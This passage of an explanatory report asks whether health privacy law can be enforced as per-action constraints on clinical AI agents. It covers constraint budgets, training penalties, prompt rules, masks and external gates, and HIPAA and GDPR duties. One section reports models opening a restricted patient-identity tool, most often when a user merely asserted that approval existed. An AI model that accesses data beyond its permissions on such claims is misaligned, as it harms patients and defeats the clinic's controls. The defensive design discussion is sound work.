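# Can health privacy law be enforced as hard constraints on each action of a clinical AI?

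## What does it mean to make a privacy rule a hard constraint on every action?

Health privacy law governs who may see, use and pass on patient information. Its drafters wrote it for doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. Clinical AI agents now do some of that work. These are AI systems that carry out clinical or administrative tasks by choosing their own steps and calling software tools, such as a record look-up. Often nobody approves each step in advance. One proposal is therefore to write legal duties as rules that a computer checks before each step takes effect, and to block any step that fails.

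### Software that advises and software that acts

Computers have advised clinicians for decades. For example, when a doctor orders a drug and the patient has a relevant allergy on file, a program shows an alert and the doctor decides what to do. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, describes this older decision support as deterministic rules that fire under predefined conditions. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions to pursue an objective, with varying degrees of freedom. Some agents only fetch information or draft text for a clinician to review. Others run bounded tasks, such as querying a record, within explicit permissions. The most autonomous agents would take clinically consequential steps without case-by-case approval, but most systems in the review work under supervision.

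Research has also focused more on AI that advises than on AI that acts. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 studies from October 2023 to June 2025 and found no working treatment planning or prescription in about 59% of them. Practice has since moved further towards action. Utah waived legal requirements so that an AI program could handle prescription refills, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four companies' pilots in the state, with two large health systems signed on. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents that click, type and move between applications to take a case from a patient's message to an insurer's authorisation form for an MRI scan. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and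 Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reports that CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience are applying such agents to referrals and authorisation requests.

For enforcement, an action is one step that an outside program could observe and stop: a tool call, a message, an order or a recommendation.

### HIPAA and the GDPR

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is a United States federal law whose privacy rules bind "covered entities", meaning health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that bill electronically. The rules also bind "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient data for a covered entity. A firm that runs an AI agent for a hospital will usually be a business associate. The rules cover protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable information about a person's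 health, care or payment for care. The same facts typed into a fitness app that has no link to a hospital or insurer generally fall outside the Act. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) points out that HIPAA long predates modern machine learning and has no provisions on matters such as prompt logging, so engineers have to translate its general requirements into design decisions.

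The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, regardless of sector. It binds organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and organisations that process data on their behalf, if they are established in the EU, offer goods or services to people there, or monitor those people's behaviour. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, and health data gets extra protection. Processing is also defined broadly. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) notes that a single customer look-up containing an email address counts. The main reason to check each action separately is that an agent makes many such calls and chooses them afresh each time, so the same deployment can comply in one conversation and break the law in the next with no change to its code.

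### A running example

Suppose a clinic gives an agent the job of adjusting the metformin dose of a patient with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Metformin is a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, so the safe dose falls as kidney function falls. The agent can read laboratory results, read the patient's identity and contact details, message a pharmacist, and send a summary to the patient's insurer.

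The agent needs the patient's kidney and blood sugar results to set the dose, but not their telephone number. If a new drug requires the insurer's approval, the insurer needs only part of the record. The clinic therefore has two rules. The agent must not open the identity details unless the task requires them, and it must not send the insurer more than the request requires.

The example is close to a real experiment. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five language models nine tasks on 100 synthetic patients, including adjusting diabetes medication and staging kidney disease. The identity tool was separate from the laboratory tool. Real records contain free-text notes, where one sentence can hold a name, a phone number and a kidney result, and Lee and colleagues concede that the separation fails there. Real toolkits are also larger. The agents in *PhysicianBench*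 (2026), a test built on a simulated hospital record system, can read notes, procedures and social history and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

The rule about identity details is stricter than HIPAA. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard limits many uses and disclosures of PHI to what their purpose requires, but it exempts disclosures and requests for treatment. Hospitals mostly implement it by job role rather than by reviewing each look-up. Lee and colleagues therefore present a check on every look-up as a restriction an institution may choose to impose on its agents, not as a legal test.

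### Budgets and hard constraints

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through reward. At step t the agent is in a state s_t, which holds everything recorded so far, including the request, the results already read and the consents on file. The agent takes an action a_t. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The action changes the state to s_{t+1}, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A reward r(s_t, a_t) measures how useful the action was. A cost c(s_t, a_t) equals 1 if the action breaks a privacy rule and 0 otherwise.

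*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a family doctor's consultation in this way, with the conversation and findings so far as the state. Fan and colleagues add that the patient's true condition is hidden, so the agent has to infer it from observations. They offer the formalism as a way to analyse clinical agents, and most existing agents contain nothing like it.

A popular way to add safety to this picture, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list first among seven, is a budget. The agent earns as much reward as it can, subject to

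E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over patients and over the agent's random choices, the sum runs over all the steps for one patient, and d is the budget. Suppose the clinic sets d = 0.1 unlawful disclosures per patient. Over 1,000 patients that permits 100 disclosures on average. One patient in every ten may suffer one, or one patient in every hundred may suffer ten, and the constraint holds either way. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR grants a hospital a quota of this kind.

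The textbook version is looser still, because it discounts later costs. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a disclosure on the agent's twenty-third action counts as 0.9^22, or about 0.098, so an agent that leaked every patient's record at that point would be within budget.

The per-action form drops the average and the sum:

c(s_t, a_t) = 0 at every t

Wachi and colleagues write the hard constraint as a threshold that each step must respect with probability 1, and the line above is the case where the threshold is zero. A budget that must hold in every individual case, such as "never more than three look-ups per patient", falls between the two forms. It protects each patient from too many look-ups, but it doesn't prevent an unlawful first one.

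A per-action constraint is mathematically a budget with d set to zero. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, makes the conversion explicit by counting each violation as 1, leaving out the discount, and requiring the total to be no more than zero. Lowering the budget from 0.1 to zero also changes how the rule can be enforced. Under a budget of 0.1, no single disclosure breaks the constraint, so a program checking one proposed action has no grounds to block it. When the budget is zero, every violation breaks the constraint, and a program can block it knowing only the present state and the proposed action, without a forecast or a tally of other patients.

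A constraint is hard if no benefit elsewhere can justify violating it. Not every clinical rule should be hard. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), which describes an agent for Australian clinicians, treats requirements as hard where compliance is mandatory and treats handbooks and medical literature as guidance that a clinician can weigh against the patient's circumstances.

A per-action check can still take earlier events into account. Whether a disclosure is lawful may depend on a consent given last week or an erasure request made an hour ago, and Kahani and colleagues build their checks on such histories. The formula allows for this as long as the state includes the trace, the time-ordered record of what the system and its users did.

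### The admissible set

Put all the rules together and they leave, in each state, a set of permitted actions:

A(s) = { a : c_k(s, a) = 0 for every rule k }

The admissible set contains the actions that the privacy rule permits in the current state. The agent may pursue its goal using only actions in this set. In the running example, when the only task is to set a dose, reading the laboratory results is admissible and opening the contact details is not. When a clinician then asks for a new drug that needs the insurer's approval, the state changes, and sending the insurer a summary becomes admissible, provided that it contains only the fields the request needs. The fields are part of the action, so sending a summary with the kidney results and sending one with the patient's psychiatric history are different actions, even though the agent calls the same tool for both.

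Chen and colleagues use an admissible set of this kind to keep consultations in a sensible order. An agent must gather evidence before it either refers the patient to a specialist or makes a diagnosis, and it can prescribe treatment only after diagnosing. The set excludes steps in the wrong order, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well among the steps that remain. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models, 70.0%, yet it failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. These missed referrals didn't violate the required order, which allowed both referral and local treatment.

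### Four places to put the rule

After choosing a rule, a developer must still decide where in the system to put it, and that choice determines whether the rule is actually a hard constraint or only intended as one.

The rule can be built into training as a penalty. The developer subtracts λ·c from the reward, where c measures violations and λ sets their weight. If winning the insurer's approval is worth 1 and a violation is penalised by 0.5, training will favour sending too much whenever the extra material raises the chance of approval by more than 50 percentage points. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but violations are still traded against reward. Chen and colleagues warn of this trade-off, and their own attempt to train it away had little effect. A small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, missed 89.6% of necessary referrals before training, 83.6% after ordinary reward training, and 82.1% after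 training with an explicit, adjustable penalty. Larger models might learn much more from the same training. Even so, the method optimises a penalised substitute for the constraint and, as Chen and colleagues note, gives no formal safety guarantee.

An instruction in the prompt takes less work and is easy to read and change. Lee and colleagues tested one that marked the identity tool as restricted under institutional policy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never opened the tool for tasks that did not need it, while the other three models did so in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. Across the experiment, needless look-ups were most common when a user simply asserted that all the tool calls had approval. So an instruction may be enough for some models some of the time, but it is only part of the text the model reads, and a user can always add more.

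A mask restricts which actions an agent can choose. If the clinic's software never offers the identity tool during a dosing task, the agent can't call it, even if someone persuades it to try. Lee and colleagues recommend masks wherever the type of task is known beforehand. But a mask can only allow or withhold an action such as "message the pharmacist". It can't check what the message contains, so the agent could include the patient's address. The problem is worse for computer-use agents, because their actions are mostly clicking and typing, which they would use for lawful and unlawful acts alike.

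The remaining option is a gate, a program outside the model that permits, edits or blocks each proposed action. The one that Kahani and colleagues built sits between the agent and its tools. For every event, it identifies the categories of data involved and the purpose, checks them against the policy and the history, and then forwards the action, removes the offending fields, or blocks it. A user can't get past this gate by writing "I already consented yesterday", because it accepts consent only when the application's own consent mechanism has recorded it. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, refuses access by default. To open a chart, a doctor needs both the right role and an assignment to that patient, and every check must pass. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the gate before retrieval,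 on the ground that filtering a record after the agent has read it is too late to enforce a rule about what the agent may see.

Only the mask and the gate can make a constraint hard, because only they work regardless of what the model has learned or been told. Either can be used alongside the other two methods, and a clinic would sensibly combine several. Fan and colleagues note that most current medical agents do not implement formal constrained optimisation, but that developers may instead introduce comparable safeguards through restricted actions, tool permissions, escalation rules and mandatory clinician review.

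### Three questions

In the formulas above, c represents whether an action actually breaks the rule. A gate has no access to this fact, so it computes a verdict from an encoded rule and whatever facts reach it. In practice, "c = 0 at every t" means only that the gate's verdict was zero every time. Whether the proposal works depends on how much the gate's verdicts can differ from the law.

Before "Send the insurer only what the request needs" can be a hard constraint, someone has to list the fields that may be sent for each kind of request and defend that list.

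The gate may not have the facts it needs at the moment of decision. To evaluate a look-up, it needs information about the look-up's purpose. The most readily available source is the agent's own account, but that is also the source we have most reason to doubt.

Passing the check is not enough to comply with the law, because the GDPR also requires organisations to assess risks, report breaches and keep records of their processing. Kahani and colleagues leave these duties outside their monitor, which covers a single session. An agent could adjust the metformin, message the pharmacist and send the insurer exactly the right fields, passing every check, in a clinic that had neglected all three duties.

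## What do HIPAA and the GDPR require, and which duties attach to a single action?

HIPAA and the GDPR both mix duties that apply to a single action with duties that apply to the whole organization, sometimes within one article. For example, one message can breach a clinic's duty not to send an insurer too much patient information, but no single message can fulfil or breach its duty to assess risks. Both laws also contain duties that fit neither category. Anyone who wants to enforce these laws by checking each action has to separate the kinds of duty first.

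### HIPAA bans every disclosure it does not permit

HIPAA's Privacy Rule bans covered entities and business associates from using or disclosing PHI except as the rules permit or require (text reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, 2026). A "use" happens inside the organisation, and a "disclosure" sends the information outside it. The clinic uses PHI when the metformin agent reads a kidney result and discloses it when the agent messages the pharmacist. This structure suits a gate that blocks by default, because the gate only has to check for a matching permission.

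The broadest permission, in section 164.506, covers treatment, payment and health care operations without requiring the patient's consent. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces the rules. *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*, its guidance, explains that a ban without such exceptions would interfere unnecessarily with access to good care. Treatment includes consultation between providers, so the permission covers the message to the pharmacist. Payment includes an insurer's decision to approve a drug in advance, so it also covers the summary to the insurer. Operations means the administrative work of running a health service. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) includes reviewing clinicians' competence, training students and setting insurance premiums.

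The current text of the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* lets a clinic disclose PHI for any provider's treatment of patients and for payment of another provider or covered entity. Disclosures for another covered entity's operations must meet further conditions. Both organisations must have, or have had, a relationship with the patient, the information must pertain to that relationship, and the purpose must be on a short list that includes quality assessment and fraud detection. A program could confirm the two relationships from registration records, but it would be harder to determine from a database whether a given note "pertains" to one of them.

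HHS has just widened this section with a new paragraph, 164.506(c)(6), which lets covered entities share PHI with social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate an individual's care (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). In Gayed's example, an insurer's care manager needs to talk to a housing agency about a diabetic patient who misses appointments because of a housing problem. The change takes effect on 19 January 2027. Encoded rules therefore need effective dates, because a gate that applied the permission early would allow disclosures it should block, and one that was never updated would keep blocking disclosures that had become lawful.

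Other disclosures need the patient's signed authorisation under section 164.508. These include most marketing, the sale of PHI, most disclosures of psychotherapy notes, and any disclosure that no other provision permits. A valid authorisation describes the information and the purpose, names who may disclose it and who may receive it, and gives an expiry date or event. The patient can revoke it in writing. Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's own notes of what a patient said in a session, kept apart from the main chart. A psychiatric diagnosis or prescription in the chart is ordinary PHI. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) notes that the rule gives no extra protection to other sensitive categories, such as genetic information. It also notes that separate storage makes the restriction on psychotherapy notes easier to operate. An agent that has no access to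 the separate store can't disclose notes from it.

Section 164.510 lets a clinic talk to relatives who are involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees or doesn't object. When the patient is absent or unconscious, the clinician decides whether this is in the patient's best interests. Section 164.512 lists twelve situations in which the clinic doesn't need the patient's authorisation, including public health reports, court orders, some police requests and research that a review board has cleared. Some of these conditions can be checked against a document, such as a court order that specifies what to hand over. Others depend on what the clinic believes. For example, it may warn somebody about a dangerous patient if it believes in good faith that the warning is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat.

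The 2021 proposal behind the new Privacy Rule would have changed some of these tests. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes a change from "professional judgment" to "good faith belief" for certain disclosures, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) listed the "serious and imminent threat" standard among the likely changes. The wording makes little difference to a gate, since a person must hold the belief or exercise the judgment either way.

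Almost every rule described so far is a permission, not a duty. HIPAA requires a covered entity to disclose PHI in only two cases: to patients who ask for information they are entitled to, and to HHS when it investigates. A gate that wrongly blocks the message to the pharmacist therefore does not violate the Privacy Rule, although the patient may be worse off.

### Minimum necessary and the treatment exemption

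A permitted disclosure can still contain too much information, so HIPAA also sets a minimum necessary standard. Section 164.502(b) requires only "reasonable efforts" to meet it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005). The standard exempts treatment, but HHS added that exemption after its original proposal. According to the commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the proposal's exemptions included patients' own requests, disclosures that other laws require and insurers' audits, but not treatment.

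The exemption that HHS eventually adopted is narrower than its reputation, because it covers disclosures *to* a health care provider and requests *by* one but does not mention uses. Applied to the running example, it gives some odd results:

- The message to the pharmacist is exempt. The agent could add the patient's home address without breaching this standard.
- The summary to the insurer is not exempt, because its purpose is payment.
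- Opening the patient's contact details inside the clinic is a use, so the standard applies, even though the clinic is treating the patient.

However, the standard places only modest demands on uses of PHI. Under section 164.514(d), the clinic must identify which groups of staff need PHI, which categories they need and under what conditions, and then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. If a nurse's role includes access to contact details, she doesn't breach the policy by opening a telephone number that she didn't need for today's dose.

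It is unclear which role an AI agent has, because the regulation refers to persons in the workforce and software is not a person. A clinic could give the agent the same access as the clinician it works for, which would open nearly the whole chart, or it could write a narrow role for each task. The narrow role seems closer to the purpose of the standard, but HIPAA does not clearly require it.

Under the rule, a clinic can write a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but HHS says that staff must review non-routine ones individually, against criteria the clinic has set. A drug approval is routine, so the clinic can list the permitted fields once and a gate can apply the list. If the insurer instead asks for five years of consultation notes, the most a gate can do is hold the request for a person to review.

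The clinic may rely on certain requesters' judgement of what they need, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. HHS mentions public officials, and the regulation also includes other covered entities, such as health insurers. So if the insurer's form asks for the latest kidney result and the current drug list, the clinic can normally treat those fields as the minimum necessary. An agent is most likely to send too much in free text and attachments.

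The 2021 proposal would have exempted disclosures to health plans from the minimum necessary standard if they were for an individual's care coordination, but not if they were for population-wide programmes, according to a meeting summary by the federal advisory committee NCVHS (2026). An insurer's care manager could then receive material that the same insurer's payments department could not. A clinic should check the text that HHS finally adopted before encoding this exemption.

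### Access, contracts, security and breaches

Patients can ask for their own records under section 164.524. A clinic has 30 days to respond and can extend that once by another 30. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the new Privacy Rule cuts the first period to 15 calendar days and keeps a single 30-day extension. To use the new extension, Gayed notes, the clinic must write to the patient within the first 15 days, explaining the delay and saying when it will finish. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026 with an effective date of 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, the congressional audit office. Compliance isn't due until 19 July 2027, so the 30-day limit still applies in December 2026.

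HIPAA's right of access will explicitly include delivery to a personal health app. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) stresses the difference between apps that serve the individual and products that act for a healthcare organisation. One company may sell both, so a gate that checks only the company's name can't distinguish a patient's request from another business's.

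Outside firms need a contract before they receive PHI. The contract limits what they may do with the data and requires them to report breaches. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, every prompt that contains a kidney result passes PHI to that company, so it also needs a contract with either the clinic or the firm that supplies the agent.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a clinic to analyze the risks to electronic PHI accurately and thoroughly, and to take measures to reduce them. After a breach, the clinic must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering it. It must also tell HHS, within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more and in a yearly report otherwise. The rules presume that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that it compromised the data.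 So if the agent sends a summary to the wrong insurer, that single action triggers the duty to notify unless the clinic's staff assess the disclosure and can show that the probability is low.

### One chart under two regimes

Suppose the metformin patient once attended a federally assisted programme for opioid addiction, and the clinic's chart contains the programme's discharge letter. A separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects that letter. Under it, the programme generally needs the patient's written consent before disclosing anything, even for payment, which HIPAA allows without consent.

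HHS has brought the two regimes closer together with a final rule issued in February 2024. The rule took effect that April, and organisations had until 16 February 2026 to comply, according to The HIPAA Journal. A single consent can now cover all future treatment, payment and operations, and a clinic that receives a record under such a consent can mostly pass it on as HIPAA allows. The main remaining difference is that nobody may use the letter in legal proceedings against the patient without the patient's consent or a special court order. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* adds that some of the changes apply to every HIPAA covered entity, because so many of them receive these records.

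For a gate, the letter's origin matters more than its content. If the family doctor's own notes say that the patient takes buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction, those notes are usually ordinary PHI. The same statement in the programme's letter has the extra protection. Yet the 2024 rule doesn't require a clinic that received the letter under the broad consent to store it separately, so the chart may have no label that distinguishes the letter from the doctor's notes.

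### The GDPR has no treatment exemption

The GDPR sets two conditions for processing health data. Article 6 requires one of six legal bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. Article 9 bans processing health data unless a listed exception applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in December 2023, in a case about a German medical assessment service, that an organisation relying on the health care exception must satisfy both articles.

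Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR allows health data to be processed for diagnosis, care, treatment and the management of health systems, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. A clinic therefore seldom needs the patient's consent to process data for care, which is separate from consent to an operation. Article 9(3) requires the processing to be done by, or under the responsibility of, a professional bound by secrecy, or by another person under a similar duty. An AI agent can't owe such a duty, so somebody who does must be responsible for its work. Article 9(4) also lets member states add conditions for health data, so an automated check built for a French hospital may be wrong for a German one.

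The right pairing of an Article 6 legal basis with an Article 9 exception rarely changes from one look-up to the next. The gate couldn't determine this pairing, but a lawyer can settle it for each purpose in advance, and the gate can then match purposes against the lawyer's list.

Article 5 of the GDPR contains its general principles, including purpose limitation, accuracy and limits on storage. The data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose and, unlike HIPAA's standard, has no exemption for treatment. An agent that opens a patient's telephone number while setting a dose may breach the GDPR in a Lisbon clinic, though the same look-up in Ohio would fall within the access allowed to an ordinary role. The data must also be "adequate", and an agent that sets the dose without the kidney results has too little data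 for its purpose.

Article 15 gives patients the right to access their data, and Article 12 gives the clinic one month to answer, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. Article 17 gives patients a right to erasure, but this "right to be forgotten" is limited in health care. It applies, for example, when the data are no longer necessary or when the patient withdraws the consent on which the processing depended. It doesn't apply where the law requires the clinic to keep the data, and it has further exceptions for public health, research and legal claims. German law makes doctors keep treatment records for ten years, so an agent that deleted last year's kidney results at a patient's request would break the law.

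The remaining articles mostly address the organisation. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, so that a system ordinarily processes only the data each specific purpose needs. It is the closest either law comes to requiring a gate on each action, but it leaves the choice of measures open and takes cost and the state of the art into account. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to be high-risk, such as large-scale processing of health data. The GDPR's preamble says that an individual doctor's patient records don't count as large-scale, but a hospital that deploys an agent across its wards should expect to need the assessment.

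The GDPR sets a much shorter deadline for reporting breaches than US law does. Article 33 requires the clinic to notify the supervisory authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### When is a recommendation a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If such a decision is based on health data, it needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The ordinary health care exception in Article 9(2)(h) isn't enough. An EU clinic could therefore rely on that exception to let an agent read kidney results, but not to let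 it change a patient's dose with no clinician involved. A refill programme like the one now running in Utah would face the same obstacle in the EU.

Most clinical agents only recommend, but Article 22 may still apply to them after the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company described the method only in outline and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

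The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the referring court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could demand an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the company that did know would owe her nothing under Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

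The closest clinical parallel is an insurer that nearly always follows another company's agent when it rates whether a treatment is medically necessary. That rating is probably a decision under SCHUFA. The metformin dose is less clear, because a clinician can look at the kidney result, knows the patient and has a professional duty to think independently, and because the ruling concerned contracts between separate businesses. But the gap in protection looks much the same when a doctor can't explain a recommendation and the vendor won't. European data protection authorities have long said that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and actually considers the case. By that standard, a doctor who checks the dose against the laboratory results has made the decision, while one who clears 200 recommendations in ten minutes probably has not.

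A clinic can't tell which of these it has from approval rates alone. Suppose its doctors accept 980 of 1,000 recommended doses. If the agent got 20 wrong and the doctors rejected exactly those, the review is working. If it got 60 wrong and the doctors caught only five, while rejecting 15 good ones, the approval rate is the same but the review is close to useless. A check made when the agent issues a recommendation also can't establish whether the doctor's review will be genuine, because the review hasn't happened yet.

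### Five kinds of duty

The table sorts these duties by what someone would have to check, and places the running example's actions beside them.

| Kind of duty | HIPAA and Part 2 | GDPR | In the metformin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or condition on one act | No use or disclosure without a matching permission | No processing of health data without a legal basis and an Article 9 exception | Reading the kidney and blood sugar results; messaging the pharmacist |
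| A condition that depends on past events | An authorisation the patient has not revoked; a contract with each outside firm; consent under Part 2 | Consent the patient has not withdrawn | Sending a result to an outside company's language model; sending the insurer the addiction programme's letter |
| A duty to act by a deadline | Access in 30 days (15 from July 2027); breach notice within 60 days | Access in one month; breach report in 72 hours; erasure without undue delay | None of the planned actions, but a summary sent to the wrong insurer starts the breach clock |
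| A duty on the organisation | Risk analysis; role-based access policies | Design and default settings; security; impact assessment | Deciding, before the first patient, whether the agent's role includes contact details |
| A duty that turns on judgement | Minimum necessary for unusual disclosures; belief in a serious threat | Data minimisation; whether human review is genuine; whether a breach creates a risk | Opening contact details when the task might need them; choosing the contents of the insurer's summary; changing the dose on the agent's recommendation |

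Contact details appear in two rows because HIPAA mainly requires the clinic to set a policy for each role, while the GDPR requires each look-up to be necessary. The insurer's summary could fill almost the whole last column because it needs a permission for payment, consent if it includes the addiction letter, and someone's judgement about how much to send.

A clinic can also move a duty from one row to another. For example, a fixed list of fields for drug approvals turns a judgement about necessity into a condition on a single action. The clinic still makes that judgement, but it does so in advance and for every patient at once, and the judgement will be wrong for some patient whose case nobody foresaw.

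### What is about to change

HHS proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalized it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in July 2026 that HHS had moved its target for a final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long term" action. The firm's lawyers expect only the less controversial parts to survive. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the draft would require encryption to match "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Someone would have to choose a standard before a program could test for it, and update that choice as cryptography changed.

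The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach and would require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. It would also rewrite Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The most far-reaching change for agents may be to the definition of personal data. Information would no longer be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the patient, so a coded kidney result could be personal data for the hospital but not for the company hosting the language model. The Parliament and the Council must both agree before any of this becomes law, and the existing articles apply until an amended text takes effect.

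The EU's European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its duties do not apply yet. It gives patients faster electronic access to their records and a right to restrict which health professionals can see them. These rights apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and to laboratory results from March 2031. From that later date, a European clinic's gate would have to check for a restriction before it let the agent read the patient's kidney results.

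## How much of the two laws has been written in formal logic?

A gate can apply a legal rule only after someone has written it in a form a program can evaluate. Researchers have gone furthest with HIPAA. By 2010, a group at Carnegie Mellon University had translated all 84 of its clauses on sending patient information. Coverage of the GDPR is patchier. The largest collection contains more than 900 formulas, but legal experts have reviewed only a small portion of them, and the parts that programs have checked or enforced are much smaller.

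### Judging a flow of information

The HIPAA work starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting it occurs in. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the "principle of transmission", meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with the person's consent. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not to tell her employer, because telling the employer would change both the recipient and the terms.

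DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) point out in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* that HIPAA fits badly with the rival view of privacy as a person's control over information about themselves. A hospital can disclose a record for treatment or disease control without the patient's consent, and it can refuse patients their own records if access would endanger somebody. Contextual integrity accommodates these rules because its test is whether a flow of information serves the purposes of health care.

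Adam Barth and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, turned the theory into a formal logic in 2006 and tried it on five HIPAA clauses. One part of each rule covers the roles of the people involved and the contents of the message, and the other covers what must have happened before or must happen afterwards. DeYoung and colleagues extended the logic to express every HIPAA requirement on sending information, and did the same for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US law on financial privacy. The two encodings, with the legal text and explanations, run to about 120 pages.

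### From clauses to one formula

DeYoung and colleagues sort clauses by whether they permit or restrict. A positive norm has the form "may send if". For example, a clinic may disclose PHI for a provider's treatment activities. A negative norm has the form "may send only if", and the standard example is that a clinic may disclose psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorised it. A message is lawful when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

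maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient and m the message. Each φ⁺ is a positive norm and each φ⁻ a negative one. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and". The whole law then becomes a single requirement that maysend(p₁, p₂, m) be true whenever p₁ sends m to p₂. This is a per-action constraint of the kind defined earlier, with a cost of 1 whenever the agent sends a message for which maysend is false.

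The HIPAA encoding's 84 clauses consist of 58 positive norms (permissions), 7 negative norms (restrictions) and 19 exceptions. GLBA, by contrast, has no explicit permissions, and a bank may send anything that no clause forbids. Leaving a permission out of the HIPAA encoding will make the gate block a lawful message (a false denial), while leaving out a restriction may let an unlawful message through (a false permit). Because permissions far outnumber restrictions, an incomplete HIPAA encoding will more often be too strict than too lax.

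Exceptions have opposite effects on the two kinds of norm. An exception to a negative norm offers another way to satisfy it, so the encoders join the exception to the rule with "or". For example, the therapist who wrote the psychotherapy notes can use them for treatment without an authorisation. An exception to a positive norm adds a condition, so the encoders join it to the rule with "and". For example, a clinic may report domestic violence, but the exception requires it to inform the victim.

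The norms also need a vocabulary of data types, purposes and roles. Data types form a hierarchy, so a rule against sending PHI also covers psychotherapy notes. Purposes form a hierarchy too, in which giving a blood test is a kind of treatment. Roles change over time, and the logic distinguishes the roles a person holds from the role they are acting in. For example, a psychiatrist who visits the clinic with a broken wrist still holds the role of provider but is acting as a patient.

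Conditions that depend on beliefs are harder to evaluate. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime caused it. The encoding includes a condition for this suspicion, but nothing in the logic determines whether the condition is true. Conditions like this, which a person has to decide, are judgement predicates. HIPAA contains others, such as whether it has become "practicable" to offer a patient the chance to opt out of the hospital's directory.

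### The insurer's summary, step by step

Suppose the metformin agent wants to send the insurer a summary to get a new drug approved. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), the companion report by DeYoung and colleagues, encodes the permission that the clinic would rely on, section 164.506(c)(1). In words, the norm holds if:

- the sender is acting as a covered entity,
- the item of information is PHI, and
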